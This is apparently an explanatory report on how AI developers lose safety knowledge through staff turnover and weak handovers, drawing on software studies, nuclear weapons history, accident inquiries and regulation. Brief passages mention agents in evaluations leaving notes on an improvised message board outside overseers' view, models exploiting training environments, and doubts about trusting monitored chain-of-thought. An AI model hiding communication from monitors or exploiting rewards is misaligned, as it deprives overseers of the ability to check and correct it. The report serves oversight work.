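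Another measure of the risk is the *truck factor*, the smallest number of people whose sudden loss would stop a project. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found that it was one or two in 65% of them. Developers agreed at least partly with the estimate in only 53% of the usable answers, so much of the knowledge may not show up in editing records. In a later study of 1,932 popular projects, Avelino and colleagues found that 16% had lost all their main developers at some point, and that 41% of those survived because new people took over.

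Rigby and colleagues concluded that simple truck factors exaggerate the risk of losing knowledge when people leave. Random departures in their simulations caused more knowledge loss than the actual departures did, probably because the largest contributors were less likely to leave. That may be less true of AI laboratories, where competitors have a strong incentive to recruit the people who know most.

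### Where documents did not suffice

Governments with nuclear weapons have strong reasons to keep good records of how to make them, so these weapons are a useful test of what records can preserve. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined the history of weapons design and interviewed designers for "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995).

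A written design did not let Soviet scientists copy the American plutonium bomb quickly. They obtained a detailed description of it from the spy Klaus Fuchs and used that design in their first test in 1949, but this still took them about four years after the war, roughly as long as the original American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons designers rely on judgement acquired by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results, so if design work stopped for a generation, later designers would to some extent have to reinvent the weapons.

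The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the country had to produce the plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Weapons designers also had an interest in saying their skills were irreplaceable. But the argument requires only that documents leave out part of what a successor needs.

A later American case shows that even experts may not know which details of their process matter. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had forgotten how to make a material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. When staff rebuilt the process, the new material at first did not behave like the old. Los Alamos National Laboratory later traced the difference to an impurity in the original ingredients that the modern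 process removed. The people who first made Fogbank apparently did not know that the impurity mattered, so they could not have told their successors about it even in a much longer handover.

AI developers have an advantage here, since they can store the exact code, data and checkpoint from a training run. A later team can then compare old and new runs directly instead of relying on what its predecessors thought was important. These records make an unexplained difference much easier to trace, though they do not preserve the judgement of the people who used them.

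### When several people know the same fact

The simplest protection against turnover is for more than one person to know something. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of leaving within a year, and one departure does not affect another. If *k* people know the fact, the chance that all of them leave is

**0.3^k**

The company has a 30% chance of losing the fact if only one person knows it, and a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if three people do.

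Colleagues on the same team do not leave independently, however. A competitor may hire several of them, or the company may dissolve the team. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the whole team goes at once. To keep each person's total risk at 30%, the chance that they leave separately in any other year has to be about 22%. The chance of losing the fact is then

**0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222^k**

| People who know the fact | Loss within a year if they leave independently | Loss within a year if the team may also leave together |
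|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.0% |

The risk of losing the fact never falls below 10%, however many teammates know it. Sharing it with someone outside the team would be more effective. If two of the three people who know it are on the team and the third works elsewhere, with an independent 30% chance of leaving, the risk falls from 11% to 14.4% × 0.3, or about 4.3%.

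This also helps explain why bad quarters can be much worse than ordinary ones. If all three members of a team know the same 100 facts, the company will lose about one fact on average in a year when people leave separately, and all 100 in a year when the whole team leaves together. A company that has had several good years could easily underestimate this risk.

The protection also weakens over time unless somebody replaces the people who leave. After two years, there is a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) that a given person has left. Even if departures are independent, the chance that all three have left is 13% after two years and 28% after three.

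The chance that knowledge holders leave together can decide whether a record is worthwhile. In the break-even rule's example with a loss of 1,000 hours, a record that takes 16 hours would save only about 14 hours if three holders leave independently, but about 56 if they may leave together.

### Turnover at AI laboratories

Public information about turnover at AI laboratories is patchy. Rapid hiring means that many staff were not present for earlier decisions, even if hardly anyone leaves. *Reflections on OpenAI* reports that an employee with one year's service was among the longest-serving 30% of staff.

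The best-known retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire. According to its *State of Talent Report* for 2025, 80% of employees stay for two years at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If employees are equally likely to leave in each of the two years, the annual departure rates are about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20%, all lower than the 30% in the example.

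These figures allow a rough comparison, but they are not the companies' own personnel data. Venture capital firms also have a commercial interest in drawing attention to talent markets and in start-ups that recruit from large laboratories. More importantly, a company-wide average does not show whether the people who understand a particular safeguard still work there. It also does not count people who change jobs within the company.

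OpenAI dissolved two safety teams in 2024, Superalignment in May and AGI Readiness in October. In February 2026, *Platformer* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded a third, Mission Alignment, and moved its members to other work. That same month, Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. Readers can learn from such announcements which teams and senior people have moved, but very little about what they handed over. A disbanded team's knowledge need not be lost if its members take it into teams that need it, but people who once shared a list of open questions may now have different managers and priorities.

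Transfers within a company deserve more attention than they usually get. In *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021), Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies and collected 41 situations where a departure had led to knowledge loss. He classified departures as permanent or temporary, sudden or anticipated, and complete or partial. An internal transfer could amount to a complete departure. One developer said that former colleagues on a new project were so busy that "we cannot even ask them questions". Robillard found his participants through personal contacts and asked them about cases of loss, so his interviews don't show how often transfers go well.

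In spring 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers from pretraining (the first stage of training on text) and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had returned by early summer. In Robillard's terms, these were temporary departures, and former colleagues could presumably still contact most of the people who moved. The moves may even have spread useful knowledge, since a researcher who has built training environments can tell a safeguards team what a model has learned to exploit.

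The timing could still have caused difficulties, because the security effort began in early April and the month-long freeze of training environments began the same month. Anthropic does not say whether any of the researchers who moved had built environments that other staff were then trying to repair. It does say that the security effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. So even a large reorganisation to improve safety can leave no one clearly responsible for a boundary between teams.

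Frequent reorganisation can also undo work that depends on personal relationships. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, examines technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. Frequent team changes made it hard for these workers to reach the knowledge they needed and to maintain relationships. They also struggled to get attention when product launches took priority and their results were hard to measure. An ethics worker may spend months finding the engineer who can change a product and earning that person's trust, then have to start again after a reorganisation. The written policy remains in place, but the new team may see no reason to follow it.

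These workers were not necessarily at companies that build the most advanced models, and their work differed from testing a model for dangerous abilities. Their experience is still relevant to evaluators, who also depend on people in other teams with other goals. A training team that knows an evaluator well may mention a small doubt over lunch. After a reorganisation, the team might have to report the same doubt on a form that has no field for it.

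### Agents that start without a memory

AI agents are an extreme case of turnover. A new agent knows about an earlier agent's work only from the files and instructions it receives, unless the software around it supplies a memory. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, an agent works on a task in its own environment and returns with a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code. *Reflections on OpenAI* reports that Codex produced about 630,000 public pull requests in the 53 days after its launch in 2025, or almost 12,000 a day. This count does not measure their quality.

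Many developers therefore put an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, in a code repository (the shared folder that holds a project's code and history). The file explains how to build and test the project and which rules to follow, much like a handover note for a new colleague. Experiments with these files in 2026 gave mixed results.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Jai Lal Lulla and colleagues had agents work on tasks from 124 pull requests in ten repositories, with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time was about 29% lower and the agents produced about 17% less text, while completing tasks to a similar degree. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues focused on whether agents solved the task. Developer-written files raised the success rate by about 4% on average, while model-generated files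 lowered it by about 3%. The files also increased costs by more than 20%.

The difference in cost may be due to the choice of tasks, repositories and agents. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally followed the files, including requirements that the task did not need, and so read more files and ran more tests. They recommend writing down only the minimum. In the interviews with machine-learning teams, by contrast, people often did not read the documents at all. Software can give an instruction file to every agent, so useful sentences and mistakes both reach all of them, as a mistake did in the Irregular tests.

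None of this tests a safety handoff. An agent that can repair code may not understand why a safeguard exists or notice that a note about it is out of date. The results for generated files also cast doubt on having an agent write missing documentation. An agent can summarise code quickly, but the next agent can read the same code, and people still have to supply any reasons the code does not contain.

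Agents also create records that people may not know about, such as the message boards in OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluations. A developer that relies on agents needs to decide where the agents may leave notes for one another, and to have people or monitors read those notes. When an agent does safety-relevant work, there may be no person who can explain it later. The company can keep the full transcript, but a long transcript has the same weakness as an old chat thread. Whoever checks the work should write down what the agent changed, and why they accepted it, before the session ends.

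### Choosing a protection against turnover

Turnover makes protection against lost knowledge more valuable, but the best kind depends on how people leave. The three main options are writing a fact down, having more than one person know it, and allowing longer handovers. For a fact that can be stated in a few sentences, writing it down usually takes the least effort, and it is the only option that still works if everyone who knows the fact leaves on the same day. It has to be done in advance, because people asked for a handover note after a layoff is announced may already have lost access to their files.

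Preserving judgement requires sharing it with other people. Wilson suggests spreading understanding through pair programming, in which two people work on the same code, and regular reviews of each other's code. Similarly, in AI development, a second evaluator could run part of a difficult test, or someone from the deployment team could help review a training environment. One of the people who share this understanding should be on a different team, because teammates may leave together. They also need to practise from time to time, because people can forget what they learned even if they stay.

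A longer handover is useful when the company knows someone is leaving. Suppose that four out of five departures come with enough notice for a proper handover, and that nine out of ten of those handovers succeed. If only one person knows a fact and has a 30% chance of leaving each year, handovers reduce the annual risk of losing it from 30% to 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 8.4%. Having a second person who knows the fact, with the same, independent chance of leaving, would reduce the risk to about the same level, 9%. The handover is cheaper because the company pays for it only when someone leaves, but it doesn't protect against a sudden departure.

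Longer handovers should be easiest when someone moves within the company, because the company still employs them. A manager could delay the move until the successor has done the task alone, or reserve a few hours a week for questions during the first months. Anthropic attached conditions to a reassignment when it set criteria for letting teams return, though those conditions apparently concerned the new work and not the work left behind.

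Staff and managers may resist all of these measures. One software architect told Robillard that some colleagues guarded their knowledge because it was their "bread and butter". Robillard also cites an earlier case study in which engineers wanted to record what they learned in chance conversations, but their manager did not think this was worthwhile. The manager may have been right about most of those conversations, but facts that only one team knows are worth recording if losing them would do serious harm, and a company can look for those facts before anyone resigns.

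## Accident inquiries and rules where failure is costly

Spaceflight, oil production and aviation have long had rules about what staff must write down, and official inquiries have examined several cases in which those rules failed. NASA navigators noticed a problem but reported it only informally. Staff on a North Sea oil platform restarted a pump without seeing the permit that would have warned them. Boeing changed the 737 MAX's design after others had begun to rely on the earlier version.

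### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, as it arrived at Mars on September 23, 1999. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and monitored it in flight, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated its path. Their calculations used a file describing the effect of small thruster firings. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the file's figures were in pound-seconds, although the written specification required newton-seconds. The navigators' software therefore underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45.

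The specification was correct, but the software's developers did not follow it, and apparently nobody tested the software from end to end. The navigators assumed that the file met the specification. In the Irregular tests, Anthropic similarly relied on a written statement about internet access that nobody had checked.

The navigators did see signs of the error. For the first four months of the flight, formatting faults made the files unusable, so the navigators relied on the contractor's emails to know when the thrusters were firing. They began to use correctly formatted files in April 1999 and noticed within a week that something was wrong. But they reported the discrepancies only informally, and when data conflicted they used email instead of NASA's formal procedure for reporting an "Incident, Surprise, Anomaly". Some people on the project did not understand what that procedure was for.

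The concern disappeared even though email had left a record of it. The formal procedure could have made someone responsible for the problem and kept it on a list of open reports until somebody closed it, whereas an unanswered message is soon forgotten. An evaluator's unanswered question could be lost in the same way at a developer that relies on Slack.

The navigators also lacked some basic facts about the spacecraft. They joined shortly before launch, after a different navigation team had worked on development and testing, and they expected the orbiter to resemble an earlier one, Mars Global Surveyor. But the new orbiter's solar array was asymmetrical, so sunlight disturbed its balance more and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by turning the spacecraft over every day, but they later dropped the plan and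 nobody told the navigators. The navigators did not learn until long after launch that the spacecraft calculated its own velocity changes correctly and sent them to Earth. The board thought comparing these figures with the tracking data might have revealed the error.

NASA planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars. In the final week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it fell to as little as 110 km. The spacecraft could not survive below 80 km, and NASA later calculated that it had descended to 57 km. Shortly before arrival, staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise its path. NASA had a contingency plan for one, but the team was not ready to carry it out because nobody had completed the necessary analysis, tests and procedures.

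Four days after the loss, the navigators asked the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two days later they had the explanation. The same conversation in April might have saved the mission, though it was much less obvious then that there was a serious fault to find.

For the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to arrive that December, NASA's board recommended both more formal reporting and more conversation. It wanted staff to write up any issue under the formal procedure, and managers to keep whoever raised it informed until it was closed. It also suggested holding a 15-minute meeting every morning and placing a navigator in the same office as the guidance engineers. The board also found that one navigator and a team leader were handling the orbiter while their organisation ran three missions, a problem that better communication would not have solved.

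### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. The judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes his findings. Little physical evidence survived, so the inquiry worked out the most likely cause largely from witness testimony.

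The platform used *permits to work*, written forms that authorise a job and are meant to keep it from conflicting with others. One permit covered the repair of a pump and another a test of the pump's relief valve, which protects against excess pressure. Workers had removed the valve and loosely fitted a metal plate in its place. When their shift ended, their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators that the job was unfinished.

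At the shift change, staff discussed the pump repair but not the valve, which nobody had mentioned in the logs either. The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places. When the pump in use failed later that evening, the operators needed the spare to keep production going. They knew only about the repair permit, so they returned the spare to service. The plate leaked, and the escaping gas caught fire.

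A permit for the valve existed, but an operator who read the pump's permit had no reason to look for it. A deployment team could similarly miss that a safeguard was switched off if that record is filed separately from the checkpoint's test results. It would be safer to file all records about a checkpoint together, so that someone who opens one also sees the others.

The written procedure required supervisors to return each permit in person to the responsible operator, which would have given the two a chance to talk. Supervisors often left permits on the control room desk instead, and the permits were often missing signatures and gas test results. The platform had no written procedure for handovers, according to the website Human Factors 101, and the lead operator decided what to mention. One staff member told the inquiry that some of the work going on came as a surprise.

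Managers did not know how badly the permit system was working because they took the lack of reported problems as a sign that all was well (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). Yet earlier that year, a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns at company headquarters about the permits, and the company had pleaded guilty over a worker's death in which the permit system was a factor. An AI developer whose handoff forms never contain bad news should therefore check a sample of them against what staff say in person.

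Because of a further communication failure, connected platforms kept operating for 30 to 60 minutes, and their pipelines fed the fire. Their managers knew that Piper Alpha had a problem but assumed they would be told to shut down if necessary. The explosion had cut off Piper Alpha's communications, so no instruction came. A rule to stop whenever contact is lost would have been safer. OpenAI plans to apply the same principle in software that ends an evaluation when nobody answers an alert.

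### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false sensor reading. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation, in which it received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews.

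Boeing originally designed MCAS, a flight-control program, for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only when one kind of sensor showed a steep angle to the airflow and another showed high acceleration. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the acceleration condition, and let it move the horizontal tail by up to about 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. These changes gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft and allowed a single faulty sensor to trigger it.

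Not everyone who needed to know about the change heard about it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, knew about it. But key certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed, said they had not. An FAA employee could therefore have truthfully said that Boeing had told the agency.

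Some people inside Boeing also learned of the change late. The company's chief technical pilot for the 737, who dealt with the FAA on training, wrote to a colleague in November 2016 that MCAS was now active at low speed in the simulator. He added that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, and the colleague replied that nobody had told them. Prosecutors later accused the pilot of deceiving the FAA, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

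The House report also found that Boeing's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. A signature on a design change therefore does not prove that the signer could have explained the change.

Poor communication was only part of the problem. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the investigators also concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. A better form does little if a company does not want to fill it in honestly. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which Republican members called partisan, but the inspector general's separate work supports the finding that knowledge of the redesign was uneven.

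Changes of this kind are hard to communicate because so many people may be relying on the old version. If *k* groups need to hear about a change, and each has an independent chance *p* of hearing, the chance that all of them hear is

**p^k**

If each of six groups independently has a 90% chance of hearing about a change, the chance that all six hear about it is only 53%. The six might be the internal evaluators, an evaluation partner, the people who run the monitors, the deployment team, the system card's writers and those who decide on release. A developer could record which groups have relied on a test result or training decision, and have software notify all of them when it changes. Each group would still have to work out whether the change affects its own conclusions.

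### Handovers that worked

Inquiries study failures, so they cannot show how often the same practices cause no harm. Suppose investigators examine ten accidents and find that staff had reported concerns only informally in nine of them. If nine-tenths of all concerns are reported informally, informal reporting is no riskier than formal reporting. If only half are, informal reporting is nine times as risky. NASA's board did not count how many discrepancies navigators had settled by email on successful missions, so its findings show how informal reporting can fail but not how often.

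Observing ordinary work is one way to reduce this problem. Patterson and her colleagues (2004) looked for 21 handoff strategies in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They found 19 of the 21 in at least one of these settings, though staff used some only when they thought it necessary.

Some of the strategies on Patterson's list concern conversation, such as meeting face to face and letting the incoming person ask questions. Others concern records, such as a summary the outgoing person writes beforehand. The list also includes having the outgoing person watch the incoming person's work for a while, and delaying the transfer of responsibility when the state of the system is uncertain. An evaluation team that received a checkpoint with an unexplained change in behaviour could use this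 last strategy, leaving responsibility with the training team until the change was explained.

These workplaces had strong reasons to hand over carefully, and their experience suggests that talk and writing work best together. But the study described their practices without measuring whether they prevented accidents. The workplaces also ran continuously with fixed shifts, unlike most AI evaluation.

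Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends a similar combination. HSE's *Shift handover* divides a handover into preparation by the outgoing staff, an exchange between both groups, and cross-checking by the incoming staff as they take over. The exchange should be face to face, in both speech and writing, and based on what the incoming staff need to know. The guidance applies to handovers between teams as well as between shifts. HSE also advises companies to complete maintenance within one shift if possible, to avoid the risk of a bad handover.

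According to HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour*, misunderstandings are especially likely when maintenance continues over a shift change, when work departs from the normal routine, when someone returns from a long absence, or when experienced and inexperienced staff work together. AI developers face similar situations, such as an unfinished repair to a training environment or an engineer who returns after months on another project. A longer conversation would be sensible in these cases, even if a short written record is enough for routine handoffs.

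HSE reports that most people notice a written warning, but only half read it and only a third comply. If the same were true of warnings in handoff records, a developer would have to use a lower value in the break-even rule for *r*, the chance that a record reaches its reader correctly. In the example with a 10% chance of departure and a loss of 1,000 hours, lowering *r* from one half to one third reduces the saving from 50.75 hours to 33.8. The record would still save more than the 16 hours it takes, but most readers would not act on its warnings, so the writer should also mention any important ones in person.

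Companies can examine their handovers before an accident happens. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) describes a programme at a British oil refinery that assessed existing practice and set out to make measurable improvements. HSE also studied handovers at 16 offshore companies, and the Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10* summarises the results. Some companies had not defined what information staff needed, gave them too little training or written guidance, and hardly ever audited their handovers. Some had also had accidents involving poor communication at shift changes. The summary does not give the number of companies with each problem.

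### What the rules require in writing

AI developers can largely decide how their teams exchange information, although several laws and guidelines now require some documentation, much of it for people outside the company.

The clearest standard for handoffs inside a company comes from banking. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, SR 11-7, on the mathematical models that banks use to price assets, lend money and measure risk. It asked banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand its workings, limitations and main assumptions, and to have people independent of the developers examine and challenge it. The guidance acknowledged that developers who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and told banks to give them incentives to do so. This addresses the complaint of machine-learning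 practitioners that nobody rewards them for documentation.

Such guidance achieves little if reviewers do not act on what they find, as JPMorgan Chase's experience shows. In early 2012, the bank introduced a new model for measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio. Staff copied data by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank's reviewers had noted that the manual process was prone to error, but approved the model anyway. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion that year, and the faulty formula was one of several causes.

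The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, and for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Providers of high-risk systems will have to prepare technical documentation before putting a system on the market and keep it up to date. It must explain important design choices and assumptions, describe the data, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This part of the law also covers how a company works internally, since providers will need written quality management procedures that include who is responsible for what.

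Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested a model and give the documentation to regulators on request. It must include the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is "designed to optimise for". A full answer on that last point could cover the rewards used in training, and perhaps whether those rewards depended on the chain of thought.

Companies that build products on the model, called *downstream providers*, are entitled to less. They must receive enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their legal duties. The minimum list includes the model's intended tasks, its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data, but not what training rewarded. A downstream company that monitors the model's chain of thought could receive everything on the list and still not know whether it can trust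 that reasoning.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns these duties into a standard documentation form. The form shows which answers are for regulators and which are for downstream providers. Downstream providers who ask for more information should normally receive it within 14 days. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years, so later readers can see what the company said at the time.

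A separate chapter of the code, for the most capable models, comes closer to covering the handoff between training and evaluation teams. It calls for developers to give evaluators suitable access and information, which may include chains of thought, relevant training data and earlier test results. But the developer decides what access and information are suitable for each test, and the evaluators may not know enough to object.

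California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. An accurate summary requires information from several teams, but the law does not prescribe how to collect it.

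SB 53 also requires companies to let staff who work on these risks report serious dangers anonymously. The company must update whoever made the report every month on its investigation and inform its directors every quarter. NASA's board similarly advised keeping people informed until their concern is closed. However, the report must concern a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so an employee who saw agents using an improvised message board might not think that it qualified.

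| Rule | Who mainly receives the information | Reach inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 | The bank's own reviewers, users and later staff, as well as supervisors | Direct, but written for banks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Regulators | Partial, through written procedures and responsibilities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Regulators and downstream providers | Indirect |
| Code of practice, documentation form | Regulators and downstream providers | Indirect |
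| Code of practice, safety chapter | Regulators and evaluation teams | Direct, but the developer decides what is appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | The public and the state | Indirect, apart from the reporting channel |

None of these rules appears to require a developer to show when its evaluators learned a particular fact about training, although most document systems can record that date automatically.

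### Safety cases before training

According to Hansard's *Offshore Installations*, a record of answers given in the British Parliament, Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators prepare a safety case for each offshore installation. The operator would have to show that it had dealt adequately with the hazards, including those from pipelines. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying this idea early in AI development, with safety cases prepared before frontier training runs.

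Early safety cases could improve the handoff between training and evaluation teams. If the training team had to state in advance which rewards it would use and whether graders could read the chain of thought, evaluators could question the plan before the company spent money on it. The two teams could also agree on what would stop the run. By release, the training team may have moved on to the next model, and changing the training would be much more expensive.

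Because the model does not yet exist, the writers of the safety case would have to rely on tests of earlier or smaller models. They could make the same kind of mistake as the navigators who expected the Mars Climate Orbiter to resemble its predecessor. Training plans also change. If nobody updated the safety case after a change in the rewards, its readers would be in the position of the FAA engineers who had assessed an earlier version of MCAS. The developer would need to compare the case with the software's record of what happened during the training run.

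A safety case can also omit handoffs. The Energy Institute reports that some of the 16 offshore companies had left shift handover out of theirs. An AI developer could likewise describe its monitors and safeguards in detail without explaining how the people who run them will learn of a change.

In the worst case, people write the document instead of thinking about safety. A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. People assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. More than 40% of the listed hazards were still marked as open when the contractor handed it over, but those responsible accepted it anyway.

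### Urgency and secrecy

People in a hurry tend to skip writing, and sometimes they are right to. If a model is attacking someone else's systems, the person who notices should stop it before filling in a form. But in the accident cases, urgency mostly took effect earlier and more gradually. Piper Alpha's operators needed a pump to keep production going. NASA ran the Mars Climate Orbiter under a policy called "Faster, Better, Cheaper", according to the second report from NASA's board. Airline Weekly reported that investigators found everyone working on the 737 MAX at Boeing could see the pressure to meet the schedule.

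This does not prove that haste caused the accidents, since successful projects also have deadlines. But the accidents do suggest that staff should prepare some records while they still have time. NASA's team could not carry out the emergency manoeuvre an hour before arrival because nobody had finished preparing it months earlier. In an emergency, people can act on a spoken warning more easily if the AI developer has already written down who may stop a run and under what conditions.

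The need for secrecy is a more serious objection, because a document that helps an evaluator can also help a competitor or a thief. A detailed record of how a developer trained its model may be worth a lot of money, and some information about biological or cyber risks could be dangerous if it leaked. Separate Slack workspaces like OpenAI's are one way to limit who sees such information.

But keeping teams apart can also create danger. In his lecture "Los Alamos from Below", the physicist Richard Feynman said that workers at the Oak Ridge plant, which enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs, were storing the uranium in ways that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. Because of wartime secrecy, they did not know what it was for, and the army did not want to tell them more. On J. Robert Oppenheimer's advice, Feynman went to Oak Ridge and said that Los Alamos could not take responsibility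 for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the process worked. The army agreed to share the information. Feynman was recalling events from some 30 years earlier and liked telling entertaining stories, so the details may not be exact.

The Oak Ridge workers needed to know what made the uranium dangerous, but not how the bomb was designed. Similarly, a developer can tell evaluators whether training scored the chain of thought without giving them the code or the full list of training data. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from public documents, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, justify the omission as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If a developer did this with internal records, an evaluator would at least know that something was missing and could ask for access.

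### Courts and paperwork

Staff may also avoid writing things down out of a reasonable fear that their words could appear in court. Prosecutors used the Boeing pilot's messages against him, although the jury acquitted him, and a written doubt about an AI model could help someone show that the developer knew of a danger. A month after the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, NASA's board found that people working on the Polar Lander had become defensive, which was worsening communication and stopping them from passing concerns upwards. The board did not say that these staff feared legal action, and the prospect of blame may have been enough to make them defensive.

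Companies change how they communicate for legal reasons. For years, Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them. In 2023, a US federal judge found that the company had failed to preserve chats as evidence for a lawsuit brought by the game developer Epic Games. Moving a sensitive discussion from a document to chat may therefore offer little legal protection. The court may still obtain the chat. If the company has deleted it, the court may draw its own conclusions about what it contained, and colleagues who needed the information have lost it too.

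American aviation offers an alternative to complete openness, a confidential reporting system that NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Its staff remove names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. Many pilots and other aviation workers evidently trust the system, since they have submitted more than two million reports, but that total does not show how much they leave out. AI developers have no equivalent legal protection for reports of near misses. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but it does not stop a court from using the company's records.

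Without such protection, a developer can still ask staff to record facts and open questions plainly, and to leave guesses about blame or legal liability to lawyers. "The model reached the internet twice on May 26, and we do not know how" gives the next team what it needs. If somebody then investigated, such a record may also help the company show later that it took the problem seriously.

Paperwork that replaces thought is probably the hardest of these problems to control, because more rules can make it worse. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reports that, after Piper Alpha, the Institution of Chemical Engineers warned against treating the permit system as a "charm". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence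 that the regulations were flawed, since the aircraft had still crashed twice in less than five months.

Long forms also draw attention away from the key information. HSE advises companies to identify that information and cut what is unnecessary, but people tend to add a question after every accident. A developer could remove any question whose answers have never changed a decision, unless the question guards against a rare but serious failure. It could ask for evidence in response to the remaining questions, such as the result of a connection test. Managers could also pick a few completed records each month and ask the people who received them what they did differently as a result.
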